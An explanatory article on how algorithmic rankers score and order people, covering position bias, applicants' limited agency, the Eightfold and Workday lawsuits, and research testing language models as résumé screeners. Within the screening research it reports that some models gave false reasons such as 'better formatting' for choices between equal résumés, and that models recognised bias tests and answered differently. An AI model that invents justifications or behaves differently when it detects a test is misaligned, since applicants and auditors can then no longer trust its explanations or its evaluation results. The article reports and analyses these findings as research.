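# How algorithmic rankings affect the people they rank, and why those people often have little agency

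## What is an algorithmic ranker, and who is ranked by it?

An algorithmic ranker is a computer program that scores each person in a group and orders the group by score. Employers use rankers to choose which applicants a recruiter reads first. Courts and parole boards use scores that predict who will commit another offence or miss a hearing. Schools and universities rank students by marks, predicted grades or how much help they seem to need. A high rank usually helps a person, for example by getting them an interview or a place on a course. In criminal justice it tends to hurt them, because the people ranked highest are those with the highest predicted risk.

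Sorting is handed to software largely because there is too much to sort by hand. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters fill posts from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that recruiters look at about 106 of them for each job. Whatever selects those 106 rules out nearly everyone else without a recruiter seeing their CVs.

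### From a record to a cutoff

A ranker starts from data about people, such as a CV, an exam record or a list of past arrests. It takes attributes from the data, meaning the facts that will count, such as years of experience or a test mark. A rule turns each person's attributes into one number, the score. The ranker sorts people by score, and a person's place in the sorted list is their rank. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the field (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021), describes the output as a permutation of the candidates, meaning the same people in a particular order. If only k places exist, the first k people (the "top-k") get them, and the k-th person's score is the cutoff.

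In an invented example, six people apply for two jobs. Each has a test mark and an experience mark, both out of 100, and each applicant's score is the average of the two.

| Applicant | Test | Experience | Score | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 1 | job |
| B | 70 | 86 | 78 | 2 | job |
| C | 84 | 70 | 77 | 3 | no job |
| D | 60 | 92 | 76 | 4 | no job |
| E | 75 | 65 | 70 | 5 | no job |
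| F | 50 | 60 | 55 | 6 | no job |

The cutoff is B's score of 78. C misses it by one point, the equivalent of two marks on the test, and gets nothing, the same result as F, who scored 22 points lower than C.

C could also win a job without scoring higher. If A withdraws, B moves up to first, C takes the second job and the cutoff falls to 77. If instead a seventh person applies and scores 79, B drops to third and loses the job, still with a score of 78. A person's rank therefore depends on everyone else's scores as well as their own. Zehlike and colleagues see this as the main difference between ranking and classification, in which a program labels each person separately. For example, an exam with a fixed pass mark of 75 would pass A, B, C and D however many other people sat it.

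### Formulas and learned models

Somebody chose the equal weights in the example and could easily write them down, and different weights would produce different winners. Many rankers work this way. In the other main type, a learning algorithm sets the weights. The producer collects past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the scoring rule until its predictions are as close as possible to those outcomes. The program then applies the rule to new people.

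A learned rule can pick up patterns that nobody intended. Zehlike and colleagues give a toy example of eight college applicants, six of whom serve as training data. By chance, every man among the six ranks above every woman. A model trained on them may then rank a new male applicant above a new female applicant even though her true score is higher.

A ranker also depends on which outcome its producer recorded. Jobindex trained its recommender on candidates' positive or negative replies to recruiters who contacted them about a job. Jobindex does not know whether the companies went on to hire those candidates, so it cannot have trained its match score on hiring decisions.

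The job site Indeed has recently moved from one type to the other. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The software first retrieves a pool of thousands of candidates. A language model splits the employer's job description into required and preferred criteria and judges each candidate on each criterion. The old rule turned every judgement into a fixed number and added the numbers up using hand-tuned weights. Candidates who scored above a threshold went on to a final reordering. The engineers objected that a sum treats each criterion separately, whereas in hiring one missing qualification can make the others worthless. They replaced the rule with a small language model that reads the criteria and the profile together and assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 5. The score is the average grade, weighted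 by those probabilities, so a candidate with a 50% probability of a 4 and a 50% probability of a 5 scores 4.5.

In a live trial, employers kept about 7% more of the candidates they reviewed with the new ranker, but it still often misordered candidates of similar quality. When two candidates were one grade apart, it put the higher-graded one first roughly 61 to 64% of the time, compared with about 51% for the old formula, where chance would give 50%. The grades came largely from another language model, so these figures are weak evidence of who would do the job well. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) found that hiring rankings built on single scores generally agreed poorly with rankings that allowed for uncertainty in the scores, so the choice of who surfaced could be arbitrary. A one-point gap like that between B and C may well be smaller than the ranker's error.

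Some rankers have no grades or criteria at all. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, set out a design that they consider typical of current matching software; most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. A language model rewrites each CV as a short text with fixed fields (role, skills, education and so on). A second model converts that text, and the job description, into long lists of numbers called embeddings, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

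score = (candidate · job) / (|candidate| × |job|)

A value of 1 means they point the same way. The program sorts applicants by this number and shortlists the top k. If an applicant asked for the equivalent of C's two marks, there would be none to show.

### Producer, decision-maker and rankee

A ranking involves three parties. The *ranking producer* builds or runs the ranker, and may be a software vendor, an exam regulator or a magazine that publishes university league tables. The *decision-maker*, such as a recruiter, a judge or a parole board, acts on the result. The *rankee* is the person being ranked, or the institution, such as a university in a league table. *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings* (Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta, 2022), a short position paper, introduced the word "rankee". Usage varies in older papers. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016), for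 instance, calls the evaluating institution the "ranker". Using that word only for the algorithm makes it easier to ask which organisation is responsible for each step.

One organisation can have two of these roles. Jobindex, for example, runs the recommender and employs the recruiters who use it. When the roles are separate, the vendor knows how the score is produced but may never learn who got the job, while the recruiter sees the list but may not know why it is in that order.

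The people being ranked often see the least of the ranking. The Jobindex recommender scores people in the CV database for jobs they have not applied for. A recruiter contacts about 23 people per job, and those people learn that somebody considered them. The others hear nothing and have no particular reason to think they were ranked.

### Why position matters even without a cutoff

A ranker often gives its user an ordered list of people without rejecting any of them, and the user starts reading at the top. People lower down get less attention because of where they are, whatever their merits. This effect is called *position bias*. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the position bias of a place in the list as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Researchers can measure it by tracking readers' eyes, or estimate it by swapping items and seeing what changes. Attention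 falls steeply in web search. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that the first Google result draws about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%.

To put a number on attention, researchers usually apply a discount:

attention at position p = 1 / log₂(1 + p)

For the six applicants this gives 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. C is three points behind A and gets half as much attention, while F is fifteen points behind E and gets only 8% less. The discount doesn't depend on scores, so a small lead near the top brings more attention than a large one near the bottom.

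*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses the same curve to show how this can affect a group. In its example of six imaginary software engineers, three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, an average difference of 0.03. Singh and Joachims put the women's loss of exposure at 30%. Calculating from the formula gives an average attention of 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. The gap is about a third of the attention first place receives, and the women's average is 45% lower than the men's.

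The curve is a modelling convention, so these figures don't measure how real recruiters behave. Zehlike and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on how to define exposure. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013), a study of the standard measure for search results, shows that other curves are workable and raises the question of why the usual one combines such a slow decline with an abrupt cutoff. Sapiezynski and colleagues object that the decline is too slow for long lists: with 100 results, the curve assigns more attention to the last eight together than to the first. They also object that the curve has no setting to adjust. Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales the values for every place by the same factor. One curve cannot describe both someone looking for a film trailer, who may stop at the second result, and someone hiring, who may read dozens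 of CVs.

In experiments, people pick less often from the bottom of a ranked list, though how much less depends on the setting. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked 142 online workers to act as recruiters and pick one or three people from lists of 10 or 20. If the order had made no difference, half of the picks would have come from the bottom half of the list. The actual share was 31% for jobs where the candidates were much alike and 18% where they varied widely. Showing full profiles immediately, instead of after a click, raised the share from 22% to 27%.

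Some of that preference for the top was surely sensible, since the lists ran at least partly from stronger candidates to weaker ones. But in *Being in the Right Place*, Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018) randomised the order of new economics papers in email alerts, so that position did not depend on quality. They still found that position affected which papers economists downloaded.

Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fair ranking* that a recruiter may look at a candidate and still discriminate, so a fair share of attention does not guarantee a fair result.

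### Scarce places and human judges

Even so, ranking is unavoidable. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, describes a single opening for a junior web developer that drew 36,838 applications. Recruiters in each arm of the experiment could shortlist 35 people, because the hiring managers had that many interview slots. With numbers like these, a person or a program has to exclude most applicants, and a lottery is almost the only way to do that without comparing them.

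People also make errors when they rank others. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science, found that reviewers gave candidates' written answers an average rating of 3.35, but gave whichever answer they read first an average of 3.52. That difference equalled the gap between the top candidate and the one in 12th place, who was on the borderline for an interview. People can also be prejudiced. Fabris and colleagues cite a well-known American experiment in which identical résumés drew 50% more callbacks under White-sounding names than under African-American-sounding ones.

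Software can have the same faults, because many rankings are built from human judgements. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that standard methods treat the judges as neutral, so the judges' biases are counted as merit. People sometimes do better than software. At Jobindex, recruiters' candidate lists were more balanced by gender than those of the recommender alone.

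### Four parts of agency

People can be more or less able to do something about how they are ranked, whoever ranks them. "Agency" here refers to four such abilities, though philosophers and lawyers mean more by the word and the list may not be complete. Each ability comes in degrees, and applicant C can illustrate all four.

C may be able to know that a ranker scored the applications, that the score was 77, and what went into it. This is often difficult even for specialists. Ferrara notes that an auditor of a hiring or credit ranker typically has the inputs and the final order but not the scoring function. An applicant usually has only one set of inputs and a rejection.

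C may be able to *change* the result by acting differently. If C retook the test and raised the mark from 84 to 87, C's score would be 78.5, which is enough for a job if everyone else's score stayed the same. A defendant whose score depends on age at first arrest cannot change that age.

C may be able to *contest* it. Suppose the experience mark of 70 leaves out a job that C held, and the mark should be 74. C's correct score is then 79, and C should have ranked above B. But this helps C only if someone with the authority to correct the record or overrule the list listens before B starts work.

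Finally, C may be able to *go elsewhere*, to an employer who cares more about test marks or reads applications in some other way. But if the other employers have all bought the same ranker, C's second application will get much the same assessment as the first.

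## What can job applicants see and change when software ranks them?

An applicant to a large company usually fills in an online form and waits for a reply. Software may compare the application with the job, score it and place it in a list, and the applicant sees none of this. Eightfold AI, a Californian company that sells such software to employers, has described the steps in engineering posts, a privacy policy and a patent. Two applicants suing the company, Kistler and Bhaumik, quote these documents at length in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026). The quotations cover most of the steps an application goes through.

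### One application, step by step

Erin Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. By her account, she applied for two senior product manager jobs through PayPal's website on 17 December 2025. The application page's address contained "eightfold.ai/careers". Kistler alleges that nobody gave her a separate notice that another company would assess her, so the address may have been the only sign of Eightfold on the page.

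The software then assembles a profile from the CV, the answers on the form and data from the employer. According to the two plaintiffs, Eightfold's privacy policy also lists professional data from outside sites, including LinkedIn, Stack Overflow (where programmers answer each other's questions) and GitHub (where they publish code). The policy covers inferences about a person's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes" as well. Applicants can read the policy but, the plaintiffs allege, cannot see or correct the outside data.

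Next, a language model compares the meaning of the CV with that of the job description. For example, an Eightfold engineer says the software can recognise that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer do similar work, despite their different titles. This could help people whose CVs don't use the employer's wording. The software also makes several narrower comparisons, and an applicant can influence only some of them.

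| What the software estimates | What it compares | What an applicant can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Skill overlap | Skills the job requires and skills the candidate has | List a skill the CV left out, or learn one |
| Title and seniority | The vacancy's title and the candidate's recent and likely future titles | Very little, beyond describing past jobs more clearly |
| Company similarity | The hiring company and the candidate's past employers | Nothing |
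| "Hireability" | How likely the candidate is to join a company of this kind | Nothing obvious |
| Match with ideal candidates | The candidate and the profiles of hiring managers and high-performing employees | Nothing, since the comparison is with other people |

Estimating hireability is odd when the person has already applied. Someone trying to move from a charity to a bank could lose points because people with similar careers rarely make that move.

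Another model combines these features into one prediction. Eightfold says this model learned from tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate and a job with known outcomes, and its marketing gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of outcomes. This appears to be better data than Jobindex had. But Eightfold calls the prediction "likelihood of success", and a model that learns from hires learns whom employers chose, whether or not those people did the job well.

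The result is the Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Only 11 scores are possible, so if 1,000 people apply, at least 91 of them must share one. Any list of those applicants has to order them by something other than the displayed score. Eightfold also stresses that the number is "not a stand-alone score for a candidate", because it describes the fit between one person and one job as the employer has specified it. Kistler could have scored 4 for one PayPal job and 2 for the other. Either score could change if the employer revised its specification, even if nothing about her was different.

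Finally, the recruiter sees the candidates in order of score. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that employers typically review only the highly ranked ones and often discard the rest before a person has looked at them. PayPal did not interview Kistler. Her score may have been too low, or a recruiter may have read her CV and preferred other people. She can't tell which happened, so she doesn't know whether to rewrite her CV, learn a new skill or try again.

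Workday, a much larger business software company, sells comparable tools. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at Duane Morris, describe them in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a post about a lawsuit against the company. Candidate Skills Match estimates how well an applicant's skills fit the role. Spotlight helps recruiters review candidates, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs, as the Jobindex recommender does.

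It is hard to say how many applications go through such a process. Kistler and Bhaumik write that nearly two-thirds of companies with more than 5,000 employees use AI to screen out candidates who seem unqualified, and that 38% use it to match and rank applicants. They took both figures from a March 2023 newspaper article, so the figures are old and second-hand. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Workday told a court employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period at issue. That figure counts applications, not people, so one job seeker may account for hundreds. It also doesn't separate rejections that followed an algorithm's recommendation from those a recruiter made after reading the CV.

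### Kistler v. Eightfold: is a match score a consumer report?

Kistler and Bhaumik filed their suit in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and it has since moved to federal court. One of their lawyers is Jenny Yang, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against discrimination at work. The law firm Jones Walker points out that the plaintiffs don't claim that the algorithm was biased, only that it operated in secret. They therefore don't have to show that Eightfold ranked anyone wrongly, which would be difficult because it would require the scores and qualifications of many other applicants.

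The plaintiffs base their case on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill, he described a company that kept files on 45 million people. The files covered matters such as drinking and adultery, and came largely from conversations with neighbours. The Act therefore covers much more than debts. It defines a consumer report as a communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's credit, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" and is used to help decide whether the person gets credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. The plaintiffs argue that the Match Score and the profile behind it are a consumer report, and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

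If they are right, applicants would have several rights that they now seem to lack:

- Before getting a report, the employer would have to tell the applicant in a separate document and obtain permission.
- Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer would have to send the person a copy and give them a chance to dispute it.
- On request, Eightfold would have to disclose the information it held about a person and where it came from.
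- Eightfold would have to investigate entries that the person called inaccurate or incomplete, and correct them where appropriate.

These rights would help someone like applicant C a lot if C's experience mark left out a past job, but they would be less useful to an applicant whose record is accurate. Kistler could dispute a job title that the software had misread, but an objection that the software gave the title too little weight would probably fail.

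The warning requirement also raises the practical question of when an employer would owe one. The plaintiffs count "a lower ranking score" as an adverse action, the legal term for a decision that triggers the warning. Under that reading, employers would have to write to nearly everyone on the list. The junior web developer job mentioned earlier would have required tens of thousands of letters. Software could easily send them, but the employer and the vendor would then have to handle the disputes.

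In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not apply to software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In its July reply brief, Eightfold said the Act addresses a different problem and denied that it compiles dossiers on applicants from third-party sources or sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

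The two sides therefore disagree about a fact as well as about the law. The privacy policy lists outside sources, but it describes what the company may collect, which can be more than it collected about a particular person. Kistler and Bhaumik allege "upon information and belief" that Eightfold used Kistler's social media profiles, location data and cookies to evaluate her. Plaintiffs use that phrase for something they have reason to suspect but cannot yet prove. They can hardly be more certain at this stage, because only Eightfold and its customers know what went into the score.

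The source of the data may matter less than Eightfold suggests. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the Act, said in guidance on hiring scores that a developer could fall under the Act by using data from any source other than the employer receiving the report, including its other customers. Eightfold advertises that its system learns from more than 1.5 billion data points worldwide, so under that guidance a promise not to collect social media profiles would not have been enough to keep it outside the Act. Built In, a technology news site, reports that the bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025. The court can still read the Act the same way, but it can no longer cite the guidance as the regulator's current view.

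Lawyers who advise employers see other ways the claim could fail. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* mentions an exemption for information about dealings only between the person and whoever makes the report. It also says Eightfold may not assemble information "for the purpose of" supplying reports to third parties, which the definition requires. An older case could also help Eightfold. LinkedIn once let recruiters look up people in their own network who had worked at the same company as an applicant, and in 2015 a federal judge held that the results were not consumer reports (Mintz's *California District Court Holds LinkedIn's Reference Searches* (2015)). The comparison is imperfect because that tool found people who might know the applicant, while the Match Score rates the applicant.

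Polenberg (2026), in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, raises the broader objection that the suit would stretch a decades-old law to cover software developers, a decision that belongs to legislators. The plaintiffs answer that the law contains no exception for AI and that Congress had computers in mind when it passed the Act. They quote a warning from 1970 about reducing a person's life to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine". The quotation is good evidence of what worried Congress, but it doesn't settle whether a company that sells ranking software is the kind of business Congress chose to regulate.

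Eightfold has a strong financial reason to fight the lawsuit. The federal Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, so a million violations would cost at least $100 million. The similar California law that the plaintiffs also rely on allows at least $10,000 per violation. The court had not ruled on the motion to dismiss when Eightfold filed its reply in July 2026, so all the claims about how Eightfold treated Kistler and Bhaumik remain allegations.

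### Mobley v. Workday: who is responsible for a rejection?

Disclosure would not help much against a ranking that was accurate about an applicant's record but unfair to older people. Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday concerns that kind of harm. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down (Fennemore's *A New Storm for Employers May Be Forming in the California Sunshine*). He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He cites rejections that arrived overnight as evidence that a machine was doing the screening, according to JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*.

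Neither fact proves much by itself. An overnight rejection suggests automation, but a simple rule, such as a required licence, could produce one without any ranking. Long runs of failure are also common when jobs attract many applicants. If one application in 50 led to an interview, and the results were independent, about 13% of people who applied 100 times would get no interviews. To show discrimination, Mobley needs to compare large groups of applicants. His legal theory, *disparate impact*, also concerns groups. A practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to.

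The first obstacle was that the employers, not Workday, had refused to hire him. Workday produced the rankings, and its position is that its customers set the hiring criteria and make the decisions, as the employers' law firm Seyfarth recounts in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was the employers' "agent", because they had handed over to its software part of their traditional job of advancing and rejecting people (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so Lin did not decide whether the software had rejected anybody unfairly.

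In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. By then four more plaintiffs over 40 had come forward. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* records their claim that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". She considered the central question to be whether the system disadvantages applicants over 40, and thought this question was the same for everyone, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations.

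Seyfarth complains that Lin gave more weight to Mobley's description of the products than to Workday's evidence of what they do. But the certification is provisional. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can contest it once the parties have exchanged evidence.

Job applicants generally don't know whether software failed to recommend them or a recruiter passed them over despite a good recommendation. In a lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring software, Mobley proposed to include people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations" (Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). People had until 7 March 2026 to join, and many would have had to decide without knowing whether they met that last condition.

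The plaintiffs' lawyers then had trouble getting the evidence themselves. They asked for the results of Workday's bias tests and for its customers' application data. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused both requests. She held that the tests were confidential legal advice, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. She also ruled that mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not oblige Workday to release the results. She refused the request for application data because Workday stores the data but has no legal right to demand it from its customers. Maatman and colleagues add that some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

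Her ruling on the tests could also weaken other applicants' cases. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. A company that does this can still look for bias and fix it, but the people it ranked may never learn what it found.

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on which of the newer claims could continue. She rejected Workday's argument that the claims under Californian law had too little connection with the state, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also held that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not the employer was liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). If these rulings stand, an applicant in another state may be able to use Californian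 law against a vendor based in California.

The same order let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a claim about "proxy" signs of disability. A proxy is a fact that stands in for another one. The plaintiffs allege that hiring algorithms can detect medical leave, or career patterns that look like treatment and recovery, and so screen out people who never mentioned an illness. Lin decided only that Hughes was entitled to add these allegations. If they are true, affected applicants could do little about it, because they could not undo a period of leave or explain a gap in their CV to the software as they might to an interviewer. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that treated Workday as an employer, because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add either.

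Workday has also argued that the federal law against age discrimination lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument earlier in 2026, the trade publication HR Dive reported. Her ruling matters more because President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using the disparate-impact theory, which leaves such cases mostly to private plaintiffs. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Three years into the case, the court had decided who may sue, under which laws and with what evidence, but not whether Workday's software ranks older applicants lower.

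## Do rankings of job applicants track their qualifications, and do recruiters correct the errors?

Outsiders rarely see the scores that vendors' software produces, so researchers have tested the general-purpose language models that such software increasingly uses. They write résumés whose quality they control, ask a model to judge them and check its answers. Commercial products such as Workday's and Eightfold's add their own data and rules, so the results don't apply to them directly.

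### Can a model find the better résumé?

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate had every qualification the other had and at least one more, so there was no good reason to prefer the weaker candidate. For each of 186 job advertisements, language models wrote a résumé that met every required qualification and no more. The researchers then removed one, two or three of those qualifications to create a weaker candidate, or added preferred qualifications to create a stronger one. They also made pairs that described the same qualifications in different words, for which the right answer was a tie. Nine models judged the pairs and could decline to choose.

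| Model | Picked the better résumé, one qualification apart | Picked the better résumé, three apart | Left equal résumés tied (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
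| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The best models rarely chose the wrong candidate when the two differed by three qualifications. When they differed by only one, even Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the better candidate in 7 to 13% of pairs. The range covers two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini. In a large pool, many applicants probably differ by about one qualification.

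Most of these errors were ties, in which the model refused to choose between the candidates. For the median model, ties made up 93% of errors and picks of the weaker candidate made up 7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. When models chose between equally qualified candidates, they sometimes gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés were formatted much alike. An applicant who asked why they weren't chosen could therefore get a false explanation.

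Real hiring is harder than this test. The models' accuracy averaged 9 percentage points lower on real résumés from a Reddit forum. Real applicants also seldom differ in such clear-cut ways. For example, one may know databases while the other has managed a team, so ranking them requires judging which matters more.

Models differ widely in how much they lower an applicant's score for a missing qualification. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent models that anyone can download on 210 résumés written for the study, covering 14 Indian jobs from software engineer to surgeon. Removing evidence of SQL, a language for querying databases, from a software engineer's résumé lowered its score by about 20 points out of 100 with GPT-OSS-120B and about 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing evidence of automated testing, which the job also required, raised the DeepSeek score by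 2 points. Some of the study's intended rankings are debatable, since 15 specialists who compared pairs of the résumés went against the intended order in about a fifth of their judgements.

The form of the question also affected the models' answers. Roy and colleagues tested six forms: yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a choice among four. After they removed three required qualifications, every model's 0–100 score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs, but some models' yes-or-no answers barely changed. Nemotron-3-Ultra became less likely to shortlist the weaker candidate in only 2 of the 14 jobs. MiniMax-M3 cut the software engineer's score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the résumé every time.

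The same score also means different things from different models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek, so an applicant who scored 60 would probably pass with MiniMax but not with DeepSeek.

A model can also score applicants on an attribute they have little power to change. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) studied Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Malt uses, score 172,800 pairings of invented freelancers with invented projects. A weighted sum of the freelancer's attributes explained 90% of the variation in the scores. The model penalized freelancers most for having too little experience and for having no past activity on Malt. Newcomers can build a record of activity only by winning a project, and the penalty makes that harder.

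### Does it matter whose résumé comes first?

Roy and colleagues showed the models each pair of résumés in both orders. All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when their résumé came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek picked that candidate less than half the time when their résumé came first. With four résumés, the researchers tried all 24 orders, and the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

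Other models instead favor the candidate listed first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on ranking candidates in groups of four. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 of a place on average, or about one place in every nine lists. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine smaller models, which overwhelmingly chose the first résumé when forced to pick between two.

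So an employer can't correct for the order of résumés with one general rule and would have to test the particular model and prompt. Applicants can do nothing about the order, since nobody tells them where their résumé fell in the batch.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) avoids the problem in a fairly simple way. The model scores each résumé separately and the program compares the scores afterwards, so the candidates' order cannot affect the result. This works less well on a coarse scale such as Eightfold's, where many applicants tie.

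### Do the models discriminate by race or gender?

Human recruiters are the benchmark. In the American experiment mentioned earlier, the callback rate was about 6.5% for African-American-sounding names and 9.7% for White-sounding ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) also cites a later experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names.

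Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time, and it output yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

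GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Its answer was yes for only the White applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443, and it gave both the same answer in the rest. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

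Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations of models, which they think was probably caused by the training that developers add to make models behave well. That is plausible, but a single 2023 model is weak evidence about a generation. The comparison with human recruiters also needs care, because a gap of two points is large when employers call back 7% of applicants and small when a model approves more than half. The field experiments also recorded real employers' decisions, whereas the models assessed invented applicants with no employer involved.

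Other researchers have reported bias against minority applicants, bias in their favour, or no bias, partly because they tested different models. Roy and colleagues compared names typical of several American ethnic groups and found 29 significant differences in Nemotron's scores and none in those of the other three models. Castleman and colleagues had models choose between equally qualified candidates. The models generally picked White men least often, but GPT-5 treated the groups almost equally.

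Bias may also depend on whether a model rates people singly or ranks them side by side. An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority claimants in single ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They had five models rate, accept or reject, and rank the same profiles under different names, in 40,726 requests. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Black applicants' job ratings were about 0.05 higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to count. Extra data let the researchers rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 of a place in the hiring rankings.

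Vohra and Ravikiran ran into two problems that may help explain the earlier disagreements. First, rewording the prompt seemed to turn the result against Black applicants, but the reworded test had put Black names on weaker applications. When both groups had the same applications, the effect of the wording disappeared. Second, the models recognised obvious tests. When shown four identical résumés under different names, they usually described the task as a check for bias, and they always declared a tie. They did so just as reliably when the résumés differed only in a hobby, so they may have declared ties simply because the résumés were equally strong. But a test with equally strong résumés cannot reveal a preference that appears only when candidates differ in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on candidates of varying quality, where the models rarely mentioned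 bias unprompted.

The treatment of ties can make an even bigger difference. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés without names for jobs in Sydney. Only a section on community activities and interests hinted at whether the person was, for example, Anglo, Chinese or First Nations. When the researchers forbade ties, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models produced ties in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared.

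Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice created the gap. This means the models did not rate minority candidates as worse, but that may not help those candidates much. An employer with two interview slots cannot interview all five candidates who tie. If the software has to produce a strict order, whatever breaks the ties decides who gets an interview, and breaking them at random would at least be neutral.

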